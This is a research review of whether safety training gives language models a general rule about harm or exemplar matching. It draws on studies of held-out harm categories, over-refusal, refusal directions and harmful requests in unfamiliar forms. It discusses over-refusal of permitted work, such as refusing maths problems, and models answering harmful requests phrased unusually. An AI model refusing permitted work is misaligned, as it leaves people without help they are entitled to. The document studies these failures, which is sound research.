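To test for a general rule about harm, researchers can leave one category of harm out of safety training and see whether the model still refuses requests in that category. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026). They first trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They then fine-tuned copies on 1,000 examples each, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half safe responses to harmful requests. The harmful requests covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal activity for others.

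Another language model wrote the safe responses by following one of four short constitutions. Three represented schools of ethics (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics), and the fourth described an assistant subordinate to humans. Two AI judges checked 700 candidate harassment requests for chemical or biological content and flagged two, which the researchers removed. The judges also checked 700 requests about illegal activity for misinformation and flagged none.

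The table gives the percentage of responses to the missing category that another AI judge rated harmful. The ranges cover the four constitutions.

| Missing category | Safety training on | No safety training | Narrow safety training | Broad safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Harassment only | 97.6 | 31.9–44.3 | 7.6–13.8 |
| Misinformation | Illegal activity only | 90.7 | 13.3–28.9 | 3.0–24.1 |

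One way to summarize these results is to calculate how much of the benefit of broad training the narrow training achieved:

transfer = (harm rate without safety training − harm rate after narrow training) ÷ (harm rate without safety training − harm rate after broad training)

A model that learned a fully general rule from the narrow examples would score 100%, and one that changed its behavior only on requests like those examples would score about 0%. Averaged over the four constitutions, transfer was 67% for chemical and biological requests and 86% for misinformation. Most of the benefit therefore transferred to categories that the safety examples did not cover, but harm rates after harassment-only training were still two to five times as high as after broad training.

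These percentages may overstate how well the training generalizes, because categories of harm overlap. One test request in the chemical and biological category asks where to buy party drugs, which also concerns illegal activity. Models trained only on illegal activity gave harmful responses to just 4.8–14.3% of the chemical and biological requests, about the same as after broad training. But the researchers had filtered that training set only for misinformation, so it may have contained requests about drugs or poisons. The results in the table are more convincing because they come from filtered data, though filtering by topic can still leave requests with similar wording. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), which disables parts of a model instead of retraining it, filters more strictly. It assigns every applicable category to each example,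 includes a check by hand, and also removes overlapping requests from the test set.

A model could also do well on the missing category by refusing nearly everything. Del Pinal and colleagues measured harm on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, where constant refusal would earn a perfect score. The 500 helpful examples in their training data probably limited this problem, but harm rates alone can't rule it out. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports that refusal training on harmful political prompts alone reduced a model's unsafe behavior on broader benchmarks from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests on a test called XSTest from 2% to 74%.

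Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-ΔΘ*, used examples from a single category of harm to adjust typically less than 5% of a model's weights. They found that the effect transferred to other categories with little over-refusal. An adjustment based on crime raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on SORRY-Bench, a broad test of whether models refuse unsafe requests, from 75.0% to 95.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 1.2% to 2.6%. But this model had already had general safety training, so the adjustment may have strengthened refusals it had learned earlier from examples in the other categories.

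Transfer also depends on the test. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied models that locate things in images. Training on direct harm alone raised refusals to 73.4% on a test of bias. Training on bias alone raised refusals to 78.5% on one test of direct harm, but only to 25.6% on another benchmark that was absent from all the training data. A developer who tests only one category left out of training could easily get an unusually good or bad result.

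Mistral-7B could also have learned about the missing category in pre-training, since its data presumably included text about chemical weapons. Before safety training, the model gave harmful responses to 97.6% of chemical and biological requests, so pre-training alone did not make it refuse them. But pre-training probably helped the model connect harassment with chemical weapons as kinds of harm. The model could still have learned a rule from safety training, because a rule about harm requires a concept of harm, which could come from pre-training.

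The problem is bigger if the pre-training data contained the safety examples themselves. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), which looks for signs of harmful fine-tuning in a model's weights, warns that pre-training data may have included public safety datasets. It therefore treats transfer between public datasets as only a partial test of generalization and adds a test on newly written data, including 98 harmful examples. New prompts rule out exact copies but not close paraphrases of text the model has read.

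Even a clean result would leave open whether the model had learned a rule about harm or adopted a decent character. Del Pinal and colleagues asked their models whether they agreed with statements typical of different ethical theories. After training on harassment alone, the consequentialist model agreed with 84% of the utilitarian statements and 32% of the deontological ones. The deontological model agreed with 35% and 96%, respectively. This difference favors the character explanation, because a rule about which requests to refuse would not produce it. But the training responses gave reasons in the language of each theory, such as "categorical moral prohibitions", so the models may partly have learned to repeat that language.

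### Estimating influence without retraining

Retraining a large model for every example would cost far too much. An influence function instead estimates how a model's response would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give the formula as:

influence of x on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

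Here θ stands for the model's parameters and x for the training example. L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts x. For refusals, f could be the log-probability of the refusal the researcher wants to trace. ∇ means the rate at which a quantity changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the loss over the whole training set. Where the curvature is high, the rest of the data strongly constrain the parameters.

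Suppose a model has a single parameter. Increasing it lowers the loss on x at a rate of 0.4 and raises the log-probability of the refusal at a rate of 3, and the curvature is 2. The influence is −3 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.6. Because the influence is positive, giving x more weight would make the refusal more likely, and removing x would make it less likely. If the curvature were 20, the influence would be 0.06.

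A model with billions of parameters has a Hessian too large to compute, so researchers approximate it. Ruis and colleagues treated the model's layers as independent and left out its attention parameters. To check the estimates, they removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

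If a refusal rests on stored examples, a few similar training requests should have most of the influence on it, and those few should differ for each new request. If it rests on a rule, the influence should be spread over many examples, and the same examples should matter for very different requests. Spread-out influence alone is weak evidence of a rule, though, because a model that relies on stored examples would also depend only slightly on each one if thousands of them were close to the request.

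Ruis and colleagues looked for these patterns in two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero, although the researchers found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the 5 million documents for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

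The documents that most influenced answers to math questions often showed how to solve the problem. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or equations, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to the others, which used different numbers. This mostly did not happen with control questions that looked alike but required no reasoning, so similar wording probably doesn't explain it.

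Contrary to the expected pattern, the most influential documents in the larger model had a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematical questions than for factual ones. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, but say the result could also be noise. Either way, how concentrated the influence is seems less informative than whether the same documents matter for different questions. The study covered only a sample of the pre-training data and none of the fine-tuning data, so it could have missed rare documents with a large effect.

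A similar test for refusals would compare the training examples that make a model refuse to explain poisoning with those that make it refuse to forge a signature. If the model uses one rule about harm, many of the same examples should influence both refusals. The test would need a control like the one for the mathematical questions, because refusals tend to share their opening words, and any example that teaches the model to begin with "I can't" could influence all of them.

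### Which examples shape refusals

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to individual fine-tuning examples. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often label, such as "violent scene requests". They selected 75 features that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a simple model of how these features relate to refusal:

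W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

X contains the activity of each feature on a set of test prompts, and Y contains the log-probability that the model begins its response to each prompt with "I can't". I is the identity matrix, and λ sets a penalty that keeps the weights small. Each number in W is a feature's weight in favor of refusing. The researchers then took a single training step on one example and estimated how W changed, either because the features' activity changed (X) or because the model became more or less likely to refuse (Y). They repeated this for 100 refusals of harmful requests and 100 answers to harmless ones.

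Single examples often affected unrelated features. One example, which paired "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" with a refusal, increased the weight of the feature for violent scenes, as one would hope. It also increased the weights of features for demeaning portrayals of ethnic and religious groups, and shifted a feature for copyright questions toward compliance. Another example, a refused question about penis size, had its strongest effect on a feature for ordinary requests for information. An example can therefore affect very different requests without teaching a rule about harm.

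Habibi and colleagues then had people review the examples whose main effects seemed to miss their purpose, removed those the reviewers judged misdirected, and retrained the model. It responded correctly to 84.0% of 200 test prompts, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 examples, mostly because it refused fewer harmless requests. The original model scored 85.0% but refused only 74% of harmful requests, while both retrained versions refused at least 96%.

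This is weak evidence that the method found the right examples. Each condition had only one training run, and there was no comparison with removing examples at random, so a smaller or differently balanced training set might have helped just as much. The fitted model was also a poor approximation of the real one. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, while always guessing the more common response would have scored 68.0%.

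Influence estimates have done better in retraining tests of emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that training on examples with higher estimated influence produced higher misalignment rates. The most influential examples differed between models. They tended to be somewhat more wrong and more assertive, but choosing examples by those qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence, and the study found no convincing explanation for their influence. Influence estimates can help a developer decide which examples to remove or rewrite, even if they don't reveal what the model learned from those examples.

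Different tracing methods can also give different results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. A developer can guard against this by choosing the method in advance, then retraining the model twice, once without the examples the method identifies and once without the same number of randomly chosen examples.

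## What refusals of harmless requests reveal

When a harmless request looks like a harmful one, applying a rule about harm and comparing the request with harmful examples lead to opposite responses. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A model that refuses only harmful requests answers it, but a model that compares it with refused questions about killing may decline, as the exemplar learner described earlier usually did when asked how to make a bath bomb.

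Harmful requests in an unfamiliar form can also separate the two, but there the model that relies on resemblance errs by answering.

A single refusal of a harmless request doesn't show that a model relies on stored examples, because a model with the rule "refuse if the word 'kill' appears" would also refuse some harmless requests. A better test is whether refusals become rarer as harmless requests become less like the training examples.

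### Harmless remnants of harmful requests

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful requests in a safety training set. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in each request, then rewrote the request with those events intact. For example, a request for how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents from an office became a request for how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. If GPT-4o would not answer its own rewritten request, the researchers repeated the extraction. They call the result a refusal trigger, meaning harmless content that a model has learned to associate with refusing.

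GPT-4o then reworded each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed the wording but kept every object and action. Level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop any number. At level 3, the filing-cabinet request became "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment."

The researchers tested these requests on a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused anything before they trained it. The table gives the percentage of requests it refused.

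| Harmless test request | Before safety training | After training on refusals and harmless answers | After training on refusals alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.63 | 71.37 | 100.00 |
| Level 1 | 3.23 | 70.56 | 100.00 |
| Level 2 | 3.21 | 64.26 | 99.60 |
| Level 3 | 2.01 | 45.38 | 96.39 |

When the training data included harmless answers, the refusal rate fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as these requests became less similar to the originals. An exemplar account predicts this decline, whereas a model with a reliable rule about harm would have refused almost none of the requests. Paraphrasing alone made almost no difference, so refusals seem to depend on similarity in subject rather than exact wording.

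Training on refusals alone produced a different failure, near-universal refusal. "Always refuse" fits every training example, and a model can follow that rule without a concept of harm or any comparison with what it has seen. With no answered examples, the exemplar formula also gives 100% refusal, but it does so for every request, however unlike the training examples. Near-universal refusal is therefore not evidence that a model matches requests to examples.

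Xue and colleagues also looked at the internal activity of Llama 2 after training it on refusals alone. They compared the model's activity on everyday questions from the Koala collection with its activity on the triggers. The questions it refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the questions it answered were to theirs. This fits the exemplar account, but the refused questions might resemble the triggers only because the model was about to refuse both. The researchers measured activity at the last token of the request, when the model is about to respond, and this model refused about 95% of the triggers. Measuring similarity in the model before safety training would avoid this problem.

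### What a few close examples change

In the bath-bomb example, a single answered question about bath salts sharply lowered the exemplar learner's refusal rate. If over-refusal depends on resemblance, harmless examples close to the refused ones should reduce it far more than distant ones. Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples made from the triggers with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. These are the results for Llama-3, in percent:

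| Test | Before safety training | Refusals plus 22,000 generic examples | Refusals plus 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions refused | 5.00 | 57.22 | 21.11 |
| School maths problems refused | 0.00 | 95.75 | 0.99 |
| Database questions refused | 0.80 | 99.10 | 5.40 |
| Harmless look-alikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.83 | 99.85 | 59.21 |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71 | 1.36 | 7.95 |

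The matched examples worked much better, even though there were only about one-ninetieth as many. But they also made the model less safe. It answered 7.95% of harmful requests instead of 1.36%. The loss of safety was greater when the researchers used reinforcement learning, where the share rose from 8.22% to 25.33%.

The results also depended on how closely the examples matched. When the researchers built the harmless training examples from level 2 rewordings, refusals of everyday questions rose from 21.11% to 54.56%, nearly as high as with the generic data, and the share of harmful requests answered fell from 7.95% to 3.46%.

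The maths result is harder to reconcile with stored examples. A maths problem about apples does not resemble a request about burglary or filing cabinets, so if the model relied on stored examples, 248 examples on such topics should have helped less than 22,000 generic ones. One possible explanation is that the generic examples differed from the harmful requests in topic and style as well as in harm. The model could then have separated the two sets without using harm, for example by refusing anything that did not look like a generic instruction. The 248 matched examples removed that option because they shared their topics with the harmful requests. The same ambiguity arises in the cue-conflict condition of Dasgupta and colleagues, where two features predict the label equally well.

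These figures depend on detecting refusals by phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which would miss a polite evasion. GPT-4o may also have left some harmful intent in the triggers, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, and a model would be right to refuse those.

### Refusal as a constant sentence

Refusals are far more uniform than other responses. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Half of the responses to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", while the most common opening among responses to harmless requests accounted for only about 1% of them.

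The researchers tested whether a model learns a fixed refusal differently from any other fixed sentence. They fine-tuned models on a mix of harmful and harmless requests, pairing the harmful ones with a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a safe response written for each request. The models learned the refusal and the unrelated sentence equally fast. Within about 100 training steps, they reproduced either one almost perfectly, even for harmful requests absent from training. Overlap with the individually written responses stayed much lower, as expected when the target text differs every time.

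The experiment shows that a fixed refusal can work as an arbitrary label, with no connection to what the user asked. It doesn't show whether the model learned a rule for recognizing harmful requests or recognizes them by their resemblance to examples, since either could lead it to answer new harmful requests with an unrelated sentence.

Zhang and colleagues found further signs of this in the gradient, which describes how much, and in what direction, a training example would change the model's parameters. For the same four harmful requests, the gradient in the model's output layer had a size of 58.6 for the fixed refusal, 54.4 for a fixed arbitrary string and 7.3 for the individually written responses. The first two gradients pointed in partly similar directions (a cosine of 0.30), while the third pointed in an almost unrelated direction (−0.05). The individually written responses were close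 to what the model already tended to write, so learning them required less change. But four requests are a small sample, and the responses also differed in length.

The fixed refusals faded when the models were trained further on 10,000 harmless instructions. In the Llama-3-8B model trained on fixed refusals, the rate of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 42% to 80%. In the version trained on individually written responses, it rose from 35% to 61%. Further training on school maths reduced refusals from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with individually written responses. Qwen2.5-7B did not show the same advantage for individually written responses. Its harmful rate rose by 30 percentage points with them and by 26 with fixed refusals, and the version trained on individually written responses ended up safer only because it had started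 safer.

The individually written responses did not reduce over-refusal either. The model trained on them refused 9.6% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest, compared with 9.2% for the model trained on a fixed refusal.

### Giving reasons without the refusal sentence

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, got a different result by changing the responses in a safety training set. A typical response in that set begins with a stock refusal and then explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the responses to the harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that Llama-3.1-8B then answered.

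| Response to harmful requests in training | Harmless look-alikes answered (XSTest) | Harmful requests answered (two test sets) |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal sentence and reason | 39 | 2 and 2 |
| Refusal sentence only | 48 | 3 and 2 |
| Reason only | 71 | 2 and 6 |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80 | 4 and 5 |
| "Thank you for asking!" and reason | 44 | 2 and 4 |
| One of 15 refusal sentences and reason | 55 | 2 and 2 |

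Leaving out the refusal sentence raised the share of harmless look-alike requests that the model answered from 39% to 71%, but slightly reduced safety on one of the two harmful test sets. Three other models showed the same pattern. A single sentence of reasoning, about as long as the refusal sentence, also led to far fewer over-refusals than the refusal sentence, so length does not explain the difference.

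The thank-you condition connects this result with the work on constant sentences. "Thank you for asking!" contains no refusal, yet it caused nearly as much over-refusal as the stock apology. Varying the apology reduced over-refusal somewhat. A fixed opening seems easy for the model to tie to superficial features of the request, whereas a reason has to fit what the user asked.

Kim and Kim tested this idea by blanking out one word of a request at a time and measuring how the model's uncertainty about the first word of its reply changed. They then judged by hand which kind of word had mattered. In the model trained on reasons alone, a meaningful part of the request mattered for 78 of 79 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. In the model trained with the refusal sentence, this was true for only 7, and a risky-sounding word mattered instead for 48.

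Zhang and colleagues saw no such reduction in over-refusal, and the reason is unclear. Their models had little over-refusal to begin with, perhaps because the training data had nine ordinary examples for each safety example, compared with four in Kim and Kim's experiment. Kim and Kim also counted evasive answers as refusals and gave more weight to unnecessary warnings. Testing both sets of models with the same judge would show how much of the disagreement comes from scoring.

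Another of Kim and Kim's experiments shows more directly how a single word can become tied to refusal. They chose five words and trained five versions of the model, one for each word, on the same 256 harmful requests. Every training response gave a reason, but only the roughly 51 responses to requests containing that version's word also included the refusal sentence. They then asked 50 harmless questions for each word, such as where to shoot a good photo. The last two columns of the table give the percentage answered, first by the version that paired the refusal sentence with that word, then on average by the other four.

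| Word in the harmless question | Refusal sentence went with this word | Refusal sentence went with another word |
|---|---|---|
| drug | 70 | 83 |
| kill | 76 | 82.5 |
| money | 36 | 42 |
| steal | 52 | 65.5 |
| shoot | 72 | 88.5 |

Tying the sentence to a word lowered the share of questions the model answered by an average of 11 percentage points. The effects for "kill" and "money" amount to only about three questions each, so they could be noise, but the share fell for all five words. The effect was much weaker than a strict keyword rule would produce, since such a rule would make the model refuse every question containing the word.

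### The same shortcut in safety classifiers

Developers also use separate models to judge whether a response is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that these safety classifiers can learn to treat refusal wording as a sign of safety. In one widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful". In another, all but 114 of 19,750 did. A classifier trained on such data can do well by relying on refusal wording, even though a response can contain both a refusal and harmful material.

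Feng and colleagues found that classifiers trained on these two sets often made this mistake. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe responses, including explanations and offers of other help, made it much less often. The shortcut was partly separate from the ability to recognize real refusals. When the researchers switched off a small set of internal components, failures caused by refusal wording fell by about 79% on one test, while a standard accuracy score for recognizing refusals changed by at most 2.11 points.

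The classifiers' mistake could come from a rule based on the wrong feature, so it is not specific evidence of stored examples. But like much over-refusal, it happens because two features nearly always appear together in the training data.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Models that refuse too many harmless requests may also answer harmful ones that don't resemble their training examples. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge for Enhancing Safety Alignment*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 refusals and 30,000 helpful answers. The model gave harmful responses to 3.5% of direct harmful requests, but to an average of 61% across four kinds of harmful request with unfamiliar wording or framing.

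Adding training examples did not reliably help. Compared with a training set of 800 refusals and 2,500 helpful answers, the larger set reduced harmful responses to only one of the four unfamiliar kinds of request. In a 70-billion-parameter model, it reduced them for three of the four. If the model were applying a general rule regardless of wording, the form of the request should have mattered much less.

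Those results used the model's single most likely response. Wang and colleagues also sampled many responses to each request and counted the request as a failure only if none was safe. With 64 samples, the average failure rate for the unfamiliar kinds fell from 61% to 18%. They conclude that the model has the knowledge to respond safely, but that refusal training does not consistently make the model use that knowledge.

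The test is generous, however. If a model refuses a request with probability p each time, the chance of at least one refusal in n attempts is:

P(at least one refusal) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that refuses a harmful request 5% of the time has about a 96% chance of refusing it at least once in 64 samples. A model that usually complies can therefore pass a test that requires only one refusal, and so can one that occasionally refuses requests at random. A useful control would be to sample 64 responses to each of a set of harmless requests and measure the share of requests the model refuses at least once. A much higher share for harmful requests than for harmless ones would be better evidence that the model distinguishes between them.

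Wang and colleagues also support their conclusion by training the model to reason about each request before responding. This reduced the average rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar kinds of request from 61% to 16%, without repeated sampling. The reasoning examples came from GPT-4o, so the model may have learned something new from them as well as using what it already knew. They checked that the model could still write code and solve maths problems, but they did not test it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so some of the improvement could come from greater caution.

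### A rule applied to an uncertain estimate of harm

Much of this evidence is also compatible with a rule. Suppose a model estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and refuses if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Because its estimates are imperfect, it sometimes refuses harmless requests, especially ones that sound suspicious. Requests that resemble harmful training examples usually do sound suspicious, so refusals would gradually become less common as requests became less similar to those examples, even though the model never compares requests with them.

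Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the quality of such estimates from the position of the threshold. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. Then:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a sensitivity of about 2.6 and a threshold of 0. If it became more cautious and refused 97% and 25%, its sensitivity would still be about 2.6, but its threshold would fall to −0.6. It would refuse more harmless requests without being any worse at recognizing harm.

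*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) measured the refusal threshold and sensitivity of 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Changing the prompt mainly moved the threshold and had smaller, less consistent effects on sensitivity. All 13 models refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing unsafe requests than when told to prioritize direct answers. The models included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, though the researchers tested these two on only about 30 requests each. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that the threshold can also move for reasons unrelated to harm, such as the addition of a blank image to the request.

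The decline from 71% to 45% in Xue and colleagues' rewording experiment does not count against a rule of this kind, because nobody measured how harmful the reworded requests seemed. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 2, they found that before the new training it refused 22% of the original triggers but only 3% of the level 3 versions, which is some evidence that the rewording made requests seem less harmful. The filing-cabinet example is evidence against this, though it may not be typical. Level 2 removed the word "legally", which should make the request more suspicious, yet refusals were rarer at level 2 than at level 1.

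The benefit of matched examples is also ambiguous. When Llama-3 is tested on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and everyday questions, replacing the generic training examples with matched ones moves the threshold from −1.2 to −0.3 and barely changes sensitivity (2.0 to 2.2), so on this comparison the model mostly became less cautious. With OR-Bench look-alikes as the harmless requests, however, sensitivity rises from −0.8 to 1.2. The negative value means that after generic training the model refused harmless look-alikes slightly more often than harmful requests. Matched examples therefore did more than move the threshold, but they may have worked by teaching the model to estimate harm better.

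Wang and colleagues' results fit the uncertain-harm account too. A model might fail to recognize the harm in an unfamiliar request, or recognize it but comply anyway. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish these failures, which need different remedies. The second is possible because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, according to work by Zhao and colleagues that *Minionese* (2026) summarizes. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that one model's refusals depended on a narrow signal of harm rather than on broader moral content. This is roughly what the uncertain-harm account requires, but a Llama model gave a different result.

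Kim and Kim's keyword experiment is the clearest evidence against that account. All five versions of the model were given the same harmful requests and reasons for not helping, so they had the same evidence about which requests were harmful. Only the placement of the refusal sentence differed. A general change in caution would have affected questions about shooting photos and stealing bases similarly, but the reduction was largest for the word that had appeared with the refusal sentence. This shows that something other than estimated harm affects refusals, but not that the model relies on individual stored examples, since a learned association with the word would have the same effect.

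Refusing 96% of school maths problems after generic training also counts against a rule about harm, because no reasonable estimate of harm would rate these problems as dangerous. The failure doesn't seem to come from resemblance to stored examples either, so it mainly shows that a model can learn to refuse on some other basis. Evidence from inside models supports this. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) found that refusals of harmful requests shared one internal direction across tasks, while over-refusals varied with the task. If over-refusals were only errors in a single estimate of harm, the two kinds of refusal would probably look more alike.

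A better test would hold apparent harm constant. Before safety training, a developer could have people rate how harmful a large set of harmless requests seem, then pair requests with equal ratings so that only one in each pair closely resembles a training example. A model that refuses when estimated harm passes a threshold should refuse both about equally often, whereas a model that relies on stored examples should more often refuse the one with the close match. If the model relies on stored examples, retraining it without the matching example should remove the difference.

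## Evidence from inside the network

A model can conform to a rule without representing it, as Hahn and Chater pointed out, so behavioral tests can't show how it reaches its answers. Measurements inside the network can show whether a model processes very different harmful requests in the same way. They can also suggest features that a tester would not have thought to vary. For example, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders before training to list the concepts that distinguish preferred from rejected responses in a training set, any of which a model might learn by accident.

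### A single direction for refusal

As a model reads a request, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. One can treat such a list as a point in space, and the difference between two points as a direction. To find a refusal direction, researchers record the activity just before the model starts its response, then subtract one average from another:

refusal direction = average activity on harmful requests − average activity on harmless requests

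Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024) found that changing chat models' internal activity along a single direction was enough to change whether the models refused. For example, adding this direction to the activity made the models refuse harmless instructions.

The rule and exemplar accounts both predict a common internal signal just before the response, so finding one does not show that the model has a rule. A model with a rule about harm should reduce requests about poison, fraud and harassment to the same signal. The exemplar model also ends with a single number, the probability of refusing, because any model that must either refuse or answer has to combine its evidence somewhere.

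Averaging can also create a single direction where the model has no common signal. Suppose a model's activity is just two numbers, and harmless requests leave both at 0. Requests about weapons raise the first number to 4, and requests about fraud raise the second to 4. If there are equally many of each, the average harmful request is at (2, 2), so the refusal direction points diagonally. Every harmful request then scores about 2.8 along this direction, and every harmless one scores 0. The direction separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, even though the model has two unconnected detectors.

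### How the wording of refusals shapes the direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, tested whether the single direction comes from the way developers write refusals. If every refusal in training begins with the same word, each example pushes the model's activity toward producing that word, whatever the request was about. Labunets measured how widely the activity spreads with a quantity called stable rank:

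stable rank = total squared size ÷ squared size along the strongest direction

The measure equals 1 if all harmful requests shift the activity the same way, and 2 in the example with two detectors. For the first words of the training refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if 16 first words are equally common.

In a model with 1 billion parameters, harmful requests from several standard test sets produced activity with a stable rank of only about 1 to 3. Labunets then paired the same 80 harmful requests with sets of refusals that used between 1 and 16 different first words, and calculated how training on each set would shift the model's activity. The shifts were more varied when the refusals used more first words, even though the requests were identical.

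Labunets also fine-tuned versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings for the refusals, and compared the versions once each refused at least 60% of the time. With more openings, the activity behind refusals had a higher stable rank, and the single direction had less influence on whether the model refused. Every version used the same questions, so differences in harm can't explain the result. A single direction may therefore partly reflect how similarly the refusals begin. The study covers one small model that had already had refusal training, so the effect might be weaker or stronger in a model that learns to refuse from scratch.

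The choice of test responses can also narrow the measurement. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) calculates its direction from one fixed refusal. This keeps style constant, but the paper warns that the direction may not cover the variety of natural refusals.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are incomplete or that need abilities they lack. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech and of harmless requests. They compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In Gemma-2-9B, typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than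 to the rest. Some of the similarity may come from the method, because most of the directions were calculated by subtracting the same average for harmless requests.

Despite these differences, all 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Adding any one of them strongly enough made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. Joad and colleagues also broke the activity down into smaller features and found a core of features shared by many categories and a long tail specific to a topic or style.

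We would expect a general rule about harm to produce a shared core of features, and some features in this core did respond to harmful or prohibited content. But the researchers measured activity just before the response, when the model may already be preparing to refuse. They suggest looking at earlier positions to separate features that respond to the request from features that produce the reply.

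*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) shows that the direction for harmful requests can affect how a refusal is worded. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B questions about itself that it already declined to answer, such as "What is your system prompt?" When they added the direction, the model still refused, but it used more words about danger and illegality, up from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same size, the figure was 1.1 to 2.2. When they switched on features associated with harmful requests, the model refused 8 of 50 harmless questions, including one about how to learn Spanish, which it called "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The researchers used only 10 requests per category to find the directions, so the exact angles and percentages are uncertain.

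### Recognizing harm and declining to help

If the signal just before the response mostly reflects what the model is about to say, the model's recognition of harm might be visible earlier. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) compared activity at the last token of the user's request with activity at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some formatting tokens. The study looked especially at the model's mistakes, because harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together when the model responds correctly.

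Harmful requests that the model answered still grouped with other harmful requests at the end of the request, but by the end of the prompt they grouped with the harmless requests it answered. The model had apparently encoded these requests as harmful but still answered them.

Zhao and colleagues then added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and had the model answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The two directions therefore have different effects, but the experiment is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment intact, because a model pushed to refuse might also say "No".

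The harmfulness direction varied more across categories of harm than the refusal direction did. This could mean that the model has many separate harm detectors connected to one way of refusing. But a model with a general rule would also need different knowledge to recognize a forgery and a poison, so the variation does not rule out a general rule.

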